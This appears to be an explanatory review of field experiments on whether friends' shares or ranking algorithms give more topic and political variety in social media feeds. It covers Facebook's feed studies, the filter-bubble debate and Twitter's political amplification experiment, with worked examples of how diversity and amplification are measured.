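# Friends' shares and ranking algorithms as sources of variety in social media feeds: what field experiments have found

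## How a feed is filled and how its variety is measured

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts or articles that a platform shows a user. Platforms such as Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social app, fill it in two main ways. They show items that the user's friends or other contacts posted or shared, and items that an algorithm picked from a larger pool by predicting what the user will respond to. Most big platforms now combine the two, and an algorithm usually also sets the order of what contacts share.

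Researchers have spent more than a decade asking whether friends' shares or ranking algorithms give people more variety. Much of the interest comes from the fear of "filter bubbles", the idea that personalised algorithms narrow what each person sees until little of it is unfamiliar or disagreeable. The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users and record what happens. Their results can seem to contradict each other, often because the teams measured variety differently or changed different things about the feed. For example, one team may have counted the items on users' screens and another the items users opened, or one may have looked at topics and another at politics.

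### From a post to a click

Facebook is a useful example because its owner, Meta, publishes an outline of how the feed is filled. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, the system first gathers every post from the user's friends, groups and followed Pages (the public profiles of businesses, media outlets and celebrities), except those that break the platform's rules. Facebook (2021), in an engineering note, put the average at more than 1,000 posts per user per day. A lightweight model narrows these to about 500. Other models then estimate how likely the user is to scroll past each remaining post, click on it or interact with it, and the system combines these estimates into a relevance score and sorts the posts by it. A last adjustment keeps posts of the same format apart, so that a user does not get several videos in a row. Meta lists no similar adjustment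 for topic or political viewpoint.

Posts from strangers take a separate route. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* covers this part: the system draws on a portion of all public content on Facebook, predicts the user's interest from what the user has recently followed, liked or engaged with, and ranks the results. Meta calls these posts "unconnected", and calls posts from friends, groups and followed accounts "connected". In the United States between April and June 2026, by the count in Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), 49.6% of feed views went to connected posts and 36.6% to recommended ones. Friends alone supplied 20.2%. (The rest came from minor features and logging discrepancies, and the count leaves out advertisements.)

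Friends' content takes up an even smaller share of people's time than of their feeds, since the apps now center on short videos from strangers. Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in an antitrust case against Meta. The court also found that friends' original posts make up less than 15% of the posts people see in the Facebook feed. In another Meta figure, friends' share is 25%, possibly because it includes reshares, which are posts a friend passes on from someone else. In the 2010s both apps showed mainly friends' content, so experiments from those years tested feeds with a very different mix of content from today's.

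Users see only part of what their friends share and open much less. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, followed "hard" news (politics, national news, world affairs) among 10.1 million American users for six months. There were about 3.8 billion cases in which a user's friend shared such a story, and in 903 million of them (24%) the story reached the user's screen. Users clicked 59 million times, which is under 7% of the stories on their screens and under 2% of what their friends had shared. The study was observational.

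Ranking affects the last step as well as the one before it, because people click less on items further down. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on a simulated version of Reddit's popular feed. Lower-ranked posts drew about 40% less engagement, though participants rarely named rank as a reason for their choices.

Exposure means that an item appeared on the user's screen, and engagement means that the user clicked, liked, commented on or shared it. The distinction is slightly blurred because, as Bakshy and colleagues point out, someone can read an article's summary in the feed without clicking. Engagement can be measured as a total or as a rate. A person who sees 100 posts on unfamiliar topics and opens 5 has a higher total than a person who sees 50 and opens 4, but a lower rate (5% against 8%). A change to the feed can therefore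 raise one measure while lowering the other.

### Why either source could narrow a feed, or widen it

The argument against friends as a source of variety rests on homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Facebook friends resemble one another in age, education, occupation, place and politics. Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015) report in *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* that, among users who state a political affiliation, an average of 23% of the friends who also state one are on the other side. This share is below 9% for a quarter of these users and above 33% for another quarter.

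Yet a contact list also includes relatives, old classmates and colleagues, whom the user did not pick for their reading habits. Much of what people see on Facebook comes from weak ties, the friends they interact with less, who tend to differ from them more. None of these people choose articles to match the user's past clicks.

An algorithm that optimises for clicks tends to offer people more of what they already read. If someone opened six football stories last week, the easiest way to win another click is to offer a seventh. But an algorithm can also draw on a far larger pool of items than anyone's friends can supply, and designers usually build in some exploration, where the system shows a few items beyond the user's known tastes to learn whether they appeal. Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, describe WeChat's article recommender as optimising clicks, likes and retention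 while balancing known interests against exploring new ones.

Contacts can also influence what a user does with an unfamiliar item after it appears. A social cue, such as a line under the headline naming friends who liked the article, may persuade people to open something they would otherwise skip.

How much of a feed each source supplies may matter more for variety than the kind of source. In *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, Wang and Chang (2026) model users who see a mix of items from accounts they follow and items from an algorithm. A modest amount of algorithmic content raised the average variety of topics compared with the follower network alone, and a large amount lowered it. These results depend on the model's assumptions, so they only suggest that algorithms could raise variety on some platforms and lower it on others.

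### Variety of topic

To measure topic variety, researchers need a list of topics and a record of what each user has read. Huang and colleagues used WeChat's 60 topic tags and the articles each user had opened in the month before the experiment. They scored every new article against that history in two ways.

Non-redundancy equals 1 if the user has not opened anything on the item's topic before and 0 if they have. The measure is easy to understand but crude, since a single click on a finance article in the past month makes all later finance articles redundant. As a check, the team also used a graded version, 1/(n+1), where n is the number of articles the user had opened on that topic.

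Their other measure starts from Shannon entropy, a number that rises as a set of items is spread more evenly over more topics. If pᵢ is the share of the items that fall under topic i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

with the sum running over all the topics in the set. A set with only one topic has an entropy of 0. With n topics in equal shares, the entropy reaches its maximum for that number of topics, ln n, which is 0.693 for two topics and 1.099 for three. Marginal diversity is the change in a user's entropy if one more item is added to what the user has read:

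ΔH = H(history plus the new item) − H(history)

A reader who has opened 6 sports articles and 4 finance articles has topic shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673. If the next article is about health, the shares become 6/11, 4/11 and 1/11, and the entropy rises to 0.916. If it is about sports, the shares become 7/11 and 4/11, and the entropy falls to 0.655.

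| Next article | Non-redundancy | Graded version, 1/(n+1) | New entropy | Marginal diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 | 1.00 | 0.916 | +0.243 |
| Finance | 0 | 0.20 | 0.689 | +0.016 |
| Sports | 0 | 0.14 | 0.655 | −0.018 |

The two measures usually agree, but they differ in the finance row. Finance is already one of this reader's two topics, so the non-redundancy is 0. It was the smaller of the two, though, so another finance article evens out the balance and raises the entropy slightly.

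Marginal diversity also depends on how much a person has read. For someone with 60 sports articles and 40 finance articles, the same proportions as before, one health article adds only about 0.049, a fifth of what it added for the lighter reader. Someone with no history has an entropy of 0 by definition, and it stays at 0 after the first article because one article has only one topic. Average changes in entropy across many users can therefore look tiny even when a fair number of articles are on new topics.

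A more serious limit is that both measures compare each article with a fixed month of past reading, so they miss repetition within the feed. If the sports and finance reader received twenty health articles in a row, each would have a non-redundancy of 1 and a marginal diversity of +0.243, even though the feed would be monotonous. The scores measure departure from past habits, which is close to what people fear losing in a filter bubble.

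### Variety of political viewpoint

A feed can cover ten topics from a single political side, so variety of topic is a poor guide to variety of viewpoint. Researchers usually measure variety of viewpoint by estimating the political leaning of each source. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used an internal Facebook classifier that scores American users from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). A Page's score is the average for the people who follow it or share its content, and a group's score is the average for its members or the people who share from it. The team classed friends, Pages and groups at 0.4 or below as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and those in between as neutral. They classed the users whose feeds they studied as conservative above 0.5 and liberal otherwise, with no neutral category.

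A like-minded source is a friend, Page or group on the user's own side, and a cross-cutting source is one on the opposite side. A feed's variety is measured by the percentages of its content that come from like-minded, cross-cutting and neutral sources. In late 2020, participants whose feeds Nyhan and colleagues left unchanged got an average of 53.7% of their content from like-minded sources, 20.7% from cross-cutting sources and 25.6% from neutral ones.

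These shares are based on who posted, so a liberal friend's holiday photographs count as like-minded content for a liberal user. Most of what people see on Facebook is similarly nonpolitical. News and explicitly political posts each made up around 7% of the median user's feed in 2020. Nyhan and colleagues counted all posts because even those with no political content can carry signals of political identity, but they acknowledge that they did not measure the slant of the content itself.

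Bakshy and colleagues instead scored individual news articles by averaging the stated politics of the people who shared each one. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative), an article shared by three liberals at −1, one moderate at 0 and one conservative at 1 gets −2/5. This measure is closer to the content, but an even-handed report shared mostly by conservatives will still be scored as conservative. The method also covers only people who declare their politics on their profiles, about 9% of American Facebook users at the time.

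### Random assignment and the size of an effect

People who choose a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts or friends, newest first) probably differ in many ways from people who stay with a ranked one, so simply comparing the two groups mixes those differences with the effect of the feed. Assigning feeds at random solves this because, with enough people, the groups match on average in age, politics, habits and everything else. Any later difference between them must then come from the feed or from chance. Huang and colleagues checked their random assignment by comparing the groups' behaviour in the four weeks before the experiment, and found no significant differences. They also ran two groups with identical feeds to confirm that the system showed no effect where there should be none.

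Some people assigned to a new feed switch back to the old setting or hardly open the app. If researchers dropped them from the analysis, the people who remained would no longer be a random selection. Researchers therefore normally compare the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. The difference is called the intention-to-treat effect, and it usually understates the feed's effect on someone who uses it.

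WeChat users' contacts share only so many articles, and when these ran out, the platform filled the rest of the feed with the algorithm's choices, a practice called backfill. Suppose contacts' shares score 6 percentage points higher than the algorithm's choices on some measure, but make up only half of the feed in the group assigned to see them. The two groups will then differ by about 3 points. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the gaps they measured between the assigned groups as lower bounds on the difference between contacts' shares and the algorithm's choices.

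Papers report effect sizes in different units, which are easy to confuse. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, like-minded sources supplied an average of 36.2% of views in the group with altered feeds and 53.7% in the other group. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, or about a third of the 53.7%. It is also 0.77 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much users typically vary around the average. Users' like-minded shares therefore typically varied by about 23 points (17.5 / 0.77). In daily terms, the average participant saw 92 like-minded posts out of 255 with an altered feed, compared with 143 out of 267 without one. Standard deviations are useful for comparing outcomes with no natural unit, such as answers on an attitude scale, but they don't show how large a change is in everyday terms. Statistical significance is an even poorer guide to size, because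 with hundreds of thousands of people in each group, a difference too small for any user to notice can be significant.

### Three ways to change a feed

Some experiments replace one source with the other, and the WeChat study is the clearest example. One group received articles chosen by the algorithm, and two groups received articles their contacts had endorsed, newest first. One of those two groups could see the contacts' names and the other could not. The platform also removed contacts' articles from the algorithm's pool so that the two sources did not overlap. Only this design compares friends and the algorithm directly, but it is somewhat artificial because few people use a feed that is purely one or the other.

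Other experiments switch ranking off. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes one in which active users of X had either the platform's curated feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. The curated feed on X also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so turning it off both reorders the posts and removes those from strangers. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of ranking on friends' posts. The same problem applies to Facebook today because, according to Meta, its newest-first option leaves out recommended content. A chronological feed is also biased toward accounts that post often, since their posts take up more of it.

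Other experiments keep the ranked feed but remove part of what contacts share. Nyhan and colleagues pushed down everything from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, using the strongest demotion that would not leave some users with a nearly empty feed. The effect on variety depends on what moves up to fill the gap. The team expected that this might be neutral content more than opposing views, because most people follow few accounts from the other side. Such results show what else was available to show each user, but they do not compare friends' shares with a ranking algorithm as sources of variety.

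All three designs change the feeds of only some users, so the groups being compared have little chance to affect one another. On WeChat, for example, fewer than 10% of a typical participant's contacts were in the experiment. But the experiments miss any effect that occurs only when everyone's feed changes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this point about the ranking experiments on Facebook and Instagram, noting that a ranking algorithm also rewards certain kinds of posts, so people may write more of them over time, and those posts then appear in both ranked and chronological feeds.

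## 2001 to 2015: the filter-bubble claim and Facebook's first measurements

The worry that people's reading is narrowing is older than Facebook's feed, and at first it concerned readers' own choices. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the case in *Republic.com* (2001), when personalisation mostly meant ticking boxes on a website. In 2011 the internet activist Eli Pariser argued that algorithms had begun to make those choices for readers. Facebook's researchers were best placed to check, and they published an experiment on friends' links in 2012 and a study of political news in 2015. The 2012 experiment did not change how the feed was ranked, and the 2015 study, which did examine ranking, was observational.

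### Readers who filter for themselves

Sunstein started from the "Daily Me", a name Nicholas Negroponte of MIT gave to a package of news and entertainment whose contents the reader picks in advance. Roughly similar services already existed. *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001), an essay that sets out the book's argument, listed Zatso.com, where users chose topics such as crime or weather for a personal newscast, and TiVo, a television recorder that taped its owner's favourite programmes and suggested similar ones.

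Sunstein argued that a diverse democracy needs people to come across topics and opinions they would not have chosen, including irritating ones, and needs most citizens to have some experiences in common. He thought free choice might not supply either, though he did not object to the convenience and granted that millions of people were using the internet to broaden their horizons. Newspapers, magazines and broadcasters had provided both more or less as a side effect. In one of his examples, someone leafing through *Time* might stop at a piece on endangered species in Madagascar and become interested. He compared these publications to streets and parks, which American courts keep open to speakers, so that people on their way to work run into protesters they had no wish to meet.

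Sunstein feared that splitting the public into like-minded audiences would cause group polarization, the tendency of people who already agree to hold more extreme views after discussing them together. In a talk about the book's revised edition, *Republic.com 2.0* (2007), he described a test he had helped to run in Colorado. Residents of Boulder, a liberal city, met to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, and residents of conservative Colorado Springs did the same. In anonymous statements afterwards, Boulder's participants had moved left, those in Colorado Springs had moved right, and opinion within each group had become more uniform. Because participants talked the issues through with one another, the test is good evidence about like-minded discussion but much weaker evidence about feeds, where people may simply scroll past an article that a friend has shared.

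By 2007 Sunstein was also uneasy about collaborative filtering, in which a system recommends to each person what people with similar tastes have liked. Such a system points readers of the liberal columnist Paul Krugman towards Anthony Lewis, and readers of the conservative George Will towards William F. Buckley. Sunstein feared that this would surround each reader with like-minded opinion, as in liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. He feared that readers would lose exposure to unfamiliar topics and to other points of view, the two kinds of variety that later researchers measured separately. He still described the process as one that people would enter "by free choice".

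### Algorithms that filter on their behalf

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser described filtering that he had not chosen. He wrote that posts from his conservative friends had begun to disappear from his Facebook feed. According to Goel's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2013), Pariser traced this to Facebook's algorithm, which had learned his left-leaning tastes from the links he clicked and tailored the feed to match. The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021) credits him with coining the term "filter bubble" for the "personal ecosystem of information" that results.

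Four years after the book, in an essay that Gizmodo republished, Pariser wrote that it had really been about two concerns. One was that algorithms would help people surround themselves with media supporting what they already believed. The other was that algorithms would rank whatever is popular above news about important social topics, which a democracy most needs. Because the first concern is about variety of viewpoint and the second about variety of topic, evidence on one may have no bearing on the other.

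Bakshy and colleagues distinguish two worries that writers often conflate, Sunstein's and Pariser's. They use "echo chamber" for people hearing only from the like-minded, and "filter bubble" for an algorithm selecting content according to a viewer's past behaviour. Friends contribute to an echo chamber because people tend to befriend others like themselves, whereas in Pariser's anecdote friends supplied the variety and the algorithm removed it.

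One man's feed could not show that this was happening generally. It also could not show that ranking was the cause, since his conservative friends might have been posting less. Testing the claim required comparing what people's friends shared with what appeared in their feeds, and Facebook had records of both.

### Hiding friends' links at random

Before asking what ranking takes away, it helps to know whether friends show people anything they would not have seen anyway. Ordinary records of sharing are a poor guide, because when two friends post the same article an hour apart, the second may have seen the first one's post, or both may read the same newspaper. Even when people do hear news from each other, the friend may add little. In one old survey, half of the respondents had learned of President Kennedy's assassination from another person, but all of them would have heard about it soon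 anyway.

In *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012) hid links from Facebook users at random. When a friend's post containing a link was due to appear in a user's feed, Facebook's system could include that pair of user and link in the experiment and assign it to one of two conditions. In the feed condition, the post appeared as normal. In the no-feed condition, the system hid the post, along with any later posts of the same link by the user's other friends.

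The experiment randomly assigned each user-link pair, so the same person could have one link removed from their feed and still see another. It put twice as many pairs in the no-feed condition as in the feed condition, but it included so few pairs that nobody's feed changed much and an average shared link still reached more than 99% of its potential audience.

To isolate the effect of the feed, the researchers used only links that a user's friends first shared after the experiment began, and left out any that the user had clicked in the previous two months. Hidden links could still reach users through private messages and wall posts, so if someone clicked one there, the team dropped that pairing of user and link from the analysis. This probably makes the measured contrast slightly larger than it would be in ordinary life, where people also come across articles in private messages.

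The experiment ran for seven weeks from August 2010. It covered 253 million users (about half of everyone who logged in to Facebook in a month), 76 million links and 1.17 billion combinations of user and link.

Users shared 0.191% of the links in the feed condition and 0.025% in the no-feed condition. The team estimated that seeing the friend's post made people 7.37 times as likely to share the link (95% confidence interval 7.23 to 7.72). They also shared sooner, at a median of 6 hours after the friend, compared with 20 hours in the no-feed condition.

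The 25 in 100,000 posted the same link as a friend, usually within a day, even though the friend's post never appeared in their feed. In an observational study, these shares would have looked like the effect of the friend's post. The chance of sharing also rose with the number of friends who had posted the link, in both conditions. Some apparent crowd pressure is therefore just the popularity of certain links among certain groups of friends.

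The sevenfold difference started from a very low base, so the feed produced only about one extra share for every 600 links it showed. But people read links much more often than they share them. In the feed condition, users shared about one in 12.5 of the links they clicked, which suggests that they clicked roughly 2,400 of every 100,000 links shown. The feed presumably had a much larger effect on what people read than on what they shared.

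### Close friends and distant ones

In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that people get new information largely through weak ties, because close friends tend to know the same people and the same things. He was thinking of information that few people have, such as job openings. It was less obvious that the argument would hold for news articles, which anyone can find.

The researchers used four measures of how close a user was to a Facebook friend, all taken from the three months before the experiment. They counted the private messages and the comments the user had received from the friend, the photographs in which both appeared, and the posts on which both had commented. To keep the comparison simple, they looked only at links that exactly one friend had shared.

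In the feed condition, people were 2.83 times as likely to share a link from a friend who had left them three comments as from a friend who had left none. In the no-feed condition, the ratio was 3.84. Close friends often share the same things even without the feed, so a close friend's post is more likely to repeat what the user would have found elsewhere.

The table shows how distant friends can have less influence per link than close friends but more in total. Distant friends' two sharing rates and the 85% are invented, but they bring the overall averages close to the measured 191 and 25. The close friends' rates follow from the measured ratios.

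| | Distant friend (no comments) | Close friend (three comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares per 100,000 links shown | 150 | 425 |
| Shares per 100,000 links hidden | 18 | 69 |
| Extra shares due to the feed | 132 | 356 |
| Times as likely to share if shown | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| Portion of links in the feed | 85% | 15% |
| Extra shares per 100,000 links in the whole feed | 112 | 53 |

In this example, a close friend's post causes nearly three times as many extra shares as a distant friend's post. But distant friends supply so many more links that they account for about two thirds of the extra sharing. The real data followed the same pattern. On all four measures of closeness, weak ties produced most of the sharing that the feed caused, even though the team counted a friend as a strong tie after a single interaction.

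Bakshy and colleagues concluded that weak ties spread "novel" information, meaning links that users would probably not have shared without the feed. They inferred this novelty from behaviour and did not examine what the links were about. A football fan might see a match report only because an old classmate shared it, but the report is still about football. The experiment is strong evidence that friends bring people items they would otherwise miss. It does not show whether those items add new topics or opposing political views.

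The experiment also leaves ranking untested. The system assigned links to the two conditions at the point of display, so the experiment covered only posts that the feed was going to show anyway, all from friends. It did not compare friends' links with an algorithm's picks or examine the links that ranking had pushed out of sight. According to Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, how much a user interacted with a friend helped determine the order of the feed in 2014. A feed that favours close friends would tend to push down posts from distant ones, who bring the most unfamiliar links.

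### Political news, from friends' posts to clicks

In 2015 the Facebook researchers directly addressed Pariser's first concern. In a post accompanying their *Science* paper, Bakshy and colleagues cited the weak-tie result as evidence against filter bubbles, reasoning that distant friends are more likely to be dissimilar. This was a plausible guess about politics, but the weak-tie experiment had not measured politics. The *Science* study did measure it, but the researchers did not change anyone's feed.

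Facebook's researchers collected 7 million web links that American users shared between July 2014 and January 2015. A text classifier labeled about 13% of them hard news, and the researchers kept the 226,000 hard-news links that at least 20 users with a stated ideology had shared. They scored each article by the politics of the people who shared it, with positive scores for conservative and negative for liberal. Fox News articles averaged +0.80 and Huffington Post articles −0.65. An article counted as cross-cutting for a liberal if its sharers leaned conservative, and for a conservative if they leaned liberal.

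The researchers then worked out what percentage of the hard news was cross-cutting at each step on the way to the reader.

| Hard news | Liberals | Conservatives | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it came from random users | 45% | 40% | |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% | 29.5% |
| Appeared in the ranked feed | 22% | 33% | 28.5% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% | 24.9% |

The biggest drop comes with the choice of friends, particularly for liberals, who lose 22 points at that step and 3 more to the feed and their own clicks combined. Conservatives lose 6 points to their friends' sharing habits, 1 to the feed and 4 to their own clicks.

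Facebook's publications give slightly different figures. The *Science* paper gives 24% and 35% for friends' links, and the announcement in Facebook's newsroom, also by Bakshy and colleagues, gives 28.9% for the feed. These small differences matter because the fall that the researchers attribute to the feed is only about one percentage point.

The paper also expresses this fall in a way that sounds larger. A cross-cutting story from a friend was 8% less likely than a like-minded one to appear on a liberal's screen, and 5% less likely to appear on a conservative's. Suppose a liberal's friends share 1,000 hard-news stories, 230 of them cross-cutting, and 240 of the 1,000 appear on the liberal's screen, which was the average rate. About 55 of those 240 would be cross-cutting if there were no political tilt, compared with about 52 after the 8% reduction. The other 760 stories don't appear because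 of ranking or because people stop scrolling, and politics has very little to do with it.

After the researchers adjusted for a story's position in the feed, liberals were 6% less likely to click a cross-cutting story than a like-minded one, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

Complete isolation from the other side was rare. Among people whose friends had shared at least one story of each kind, 99% saw a like-minded story and 96% saw a cross-cutting one. The gap was wider for clicks, as 87% of the same people opened at least one like-minded story and 54% opened at least one cross-cutting one.

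"Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook" concluded that individual choices limited people's exposure to challenging content more than algorithms did, and that the power to see the other side's perspectives "lies first and foremost with individuals". Pariser accepted that ranking had a smaller effect than he would have guessed, but not that the effect was unimportant. Other critics were much harsher.

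### Who was in the sample

Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?*, examined the sampling details in the paper's supplement. Only 9% of adult users stated a political affiliation, and the researchers could place only 46% of those on their scale, which leaves about 4%. They also required people to log in at least four days a week, which excluded roughly 30% of users. Hargittai objected that the sampling method was related to the behavior under study. People who state their politics on their profiles probably read political news differently from people who don't, and a sample of 10 million doesn't correct for that difference.

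In reply, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) put the sample at 25% of active American adults on Facebook. Both percentages can be right, because Hargittai's 4% is a share of all adult users, while 10.1 million people at 25% implies a pool of about 40 million. The researchers said they chose these people deliberately, because many questions about echo chambers and filter bubbles concern the politically engaged. They agreed that the data did not suit estimates for people without strong opinions. Men were more likely than women to state a leaning (30.6% against 21.9%), and frequent visitors were more likely to do so than occasional ones.

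In a preliminary analysis included in the reply, users with a weaker stated leaning had more cross-cutting news at every step. An average user's news may therefore have been more mixed than the study's figures indicate, but this does not show whether ranking tilted their feed by more or less than 5 to 8%.

A click on a cross-cutting story is also a poor sign of an open mind. The political scientist Diana Mutz told the *New York Times* that people who are really into politics expose themselves to everything, sometimes to make fun of the other side or to argue against it better.

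The dispute seems to have affected the wording. In the online version of May 7, which Hargittai quotes, the authors wrote that they "conclusively establish" that, on average, choices limit exposure on Facebook more than algorithms do. The printed version of June 5 omits "conclusively" and applies the claim to "the population under study here".

### Whether choice and ranking can be compared

In *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (Social Media Collective, 2015), the communication scholar Christian Sandvig objected to comparing the algorithm's effect with that of users' own choices. Users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered, so the two effects add up. He likened the comparison to studying coal miners who smoke and announcing that smoking is less dangerous than mining. The sensible reading was that both the algorithm and users' choices narrowed what people saw, though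 the algorithm did so only modestly.

This objection is right about the blame, but it is still useful to know which effect is larger. In the paper's data, the answer depends on the reader's politics. Pariser noted that for liberals, ranking reduced cross-cutting news slightly more than clicks did (8% against 6%), while for conservatives, clicks reduced it far more than ranking did (17% against 5%). The claim that choice outweighs the algorithm clearly holds only if choosing one's friends also counts as choice.

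A deeper difficulty is that ranking and clicking affect each other. Sandvig reports from the supplement that a link at the top of the feed was about 10 to 15% more likely to get a click than the same link in 40th place. The algorithm also used people's past clicks to order the feed. If conservatives skip cross-cutting stories and the feed then shows them fewer, the study counts the loss as an effect of ranking, even though the users' habits started it. The authors adjusted for the effect of position on clicks, but that doesn't correct for the effect of past clicks on ranking.

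The study's baseline is also a problem, because it compares the feed with everything a user's friends shared, which at over 1,000 posts a day is more than anyone could read. Without ranking, people would have seen some other selection, such as the newest posts, and the study can't show how much cross-cutting news that selection would have contained.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci raised a different problem in Noema. In August 2014 her Facebook feed filled with the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity stunt, while her friends' posts about the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, reached her only on Twitter. This was Pariser's second concern, and the study could not have detected it, even though the episode fell within its six months. If ranking pushes down liberal and conservative news equally in favour of charity videos, the cross-cutting percentage of the remaining news does not change.

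Pariser saw a worrying clue in the *Science* study, and wrote that hard news made up only 7% of what people clicked on Facebook. But the study's 7% is the proportion of the hard-news stories in their feeds that users clicked. Users therefore passed over most of the hard news they saw, but the figure doesn't show whether the algorithm had favoured lighter material.

### Friends, the company and the date

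The study treated a person's friends as separate from Facebook's algorithms. But Facebook suggests new friends through a feature called People You May Know, so an algorithm helps determine whose posts can reach the feed. Messing, one of the study's three authors, conceded the point in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), writing that the claim about individual choice had ignored the possible influence of friend recommendations.

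Facebook's friend suggestions, People You May Know, could matter a lot, because most of the narrowing for liberals came from their choice of friends. The effect could also be very small if, as the 2015 paper argues, Facebook friendships mainly reflect school, family and work, and the feature often suggested people whom users would have added anyway. The study could not settle this because it had no data on which friendships began with a suggestion or what users' networks would have looked like without the suggestions. It also covered only news that friends shared, leaving out Pages and groups, which Facebook's software also recommends.

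The study's three authors all worked for Facebook, which also funded them. They said the company placed no restrictions on the design or publication beyond its data policy and ethics review, and they posted the code and summary data behind the main results. Pariser called the study good science, but pointed out that no outsider could repeat it without Facebook's permission and that Facebook decides which studies come out. Tufekci wrote that journalists had asked how the company vets research for publication and had received no clear answer.

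Sandvig and Pariser added that the algorithm keeps changing, so an average for six months of 2014 might not hold later. Messing noted that in a repeat of the analysis on 2020 data, liberals saw far more cross-cutting news than in 2014 and conservatives saw less.

In their reply, the authors listed the questions they thought observation alone could not answer, including whether people avoid a story because it comes from the other side and how changes to the ranking algorithm affect what they choose to read. They wrote that researchers would need experiments, or natural events that work like experiments, to answer such causal questions.

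## 2016 to 2021: experiments on Twitter, Facebook news subscriptions and Spotify

Twitter began an experiment about a year after Facebook's researchers called for such work, but it published no results on politics until 2021. In 2018 an economist from outside Facebook found a way to test its algorithm without the company's help, and in 2019 Spotify tested personalised podcast recommendations on nearly a million listeners. Each experiment compared the algorithm with a different alternative, and only Twitter's alternative was a feed of what a user's contacts shared.

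### Twitter's chronological control group

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts on the old chronological feed and added a random 1% of new accounts to that group. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a random 4% of accounts on the ranked feed. Nearly 2 million people in the chronological group were using Twitter daily in 2020. All the researchers worked for Twitter or consulted for it.

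The ranked feed reordered tweets and added some from accounts the user did not follow. These were often tweets that someone the user followed had liked. The chronological feed would have shown them only if that person had retweeted them. The ranked feed therefore still relied heavily on contacts, but it used their likes as well as their retweets to select tweets.

The comparison is slightly imprecise. Users with the ranked feed could turn it off on their phones, and the researchers still counted those who did in the ranked group. Users in the chronological group still got recommendations elsewhere on Twitter, including suggestions of whom to follow.

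### How amplification is computed

The researchers started from a set of tweets, such as everything a party's legislators wrote, and counted the people who saw at least one of them on a given day. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. If R is the number of such people in the ranked group and C the number in the chronological group, then

amplification = ((R + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1) × 100%

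The chronological count is multiplied by 4 because the ranked group was four times as large, and the added 1 prevents division by zero when nobody in the chronological group saw a tweet. Suppose 1,000 chronological users and 8,000 ranked users saw a party's tweets one day. Amplification is then 8,001/4,004 − 1, or about 100%, so someone with a ranked feed was twice as likely to see the party's tweets.

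The team applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every party, in some cases by more than 200%. The researchers then compared the largest mainstream left-wing and right-wing parties in each country.

| Country | Left or centre-left | Right or centre-right | Amplified more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals (43%) | Conservatives (167%) | Right |
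| United Kingdom | Labour (112%) | Conservatives (176%) | Right |
| United States | Democrats | Republicans | Right |
| France | Socialists | Republicans | Right |
| Spain | Socialists (PSOE) | People's Party | Right |
| Japan | Constitutional Democrats | Liberal Democrats | Right |
| Germany | Social Democrats | CDU/CSU | No significant difference |

Being in government does not explain the pattern, because the Conservatives governed in Britain but were in opposition in Canada. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties did.

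The results for American news were weaker and depended on who rated the outlets. Using ratings from AllSides, a company that grades media bias, Huszár and colleagues found that ranking helped partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. With ratings from a similar company, Ad Fontes Media, the most left-wing outlets gained 10.5%, noticeably less than the others.

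### Why a party's reach does not measure variety

For individual politicians, amplification ranged from below zero to about 400% and was not significantly linked to party. These results can differ from those for whole parties because politicians' audiences overlap.

Suppose two parties have two politicians each, the ranked and chronological groups are the same size, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 people to 200. In one party, both politicians reach the same 100 people in the chronological group but two separate sets of 200 in the ranked group. The party's reach rises from 100 to 400, so its amplification is 300%. In the other party, the politicians reach separate sets of 100 people in the chronological group but the same 200 in the ranked group. The party reaches 200 people in each group, so its amplification is zero.

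Amplification does not measure the variety in anyone's feed, because it depends only on how many people a party reached, not on what else each of them saw. Ranking could have produced the 167% amplification of Canadian Conservatives' tweets by showing them mainly to conservatives, which would probably have made those users' feeds more one-sided, or mainly to liberals, which would have made their feeds more mixed. The measure also counts someone who saw one Conservative tweet in a day the same as someone who saw fifty.

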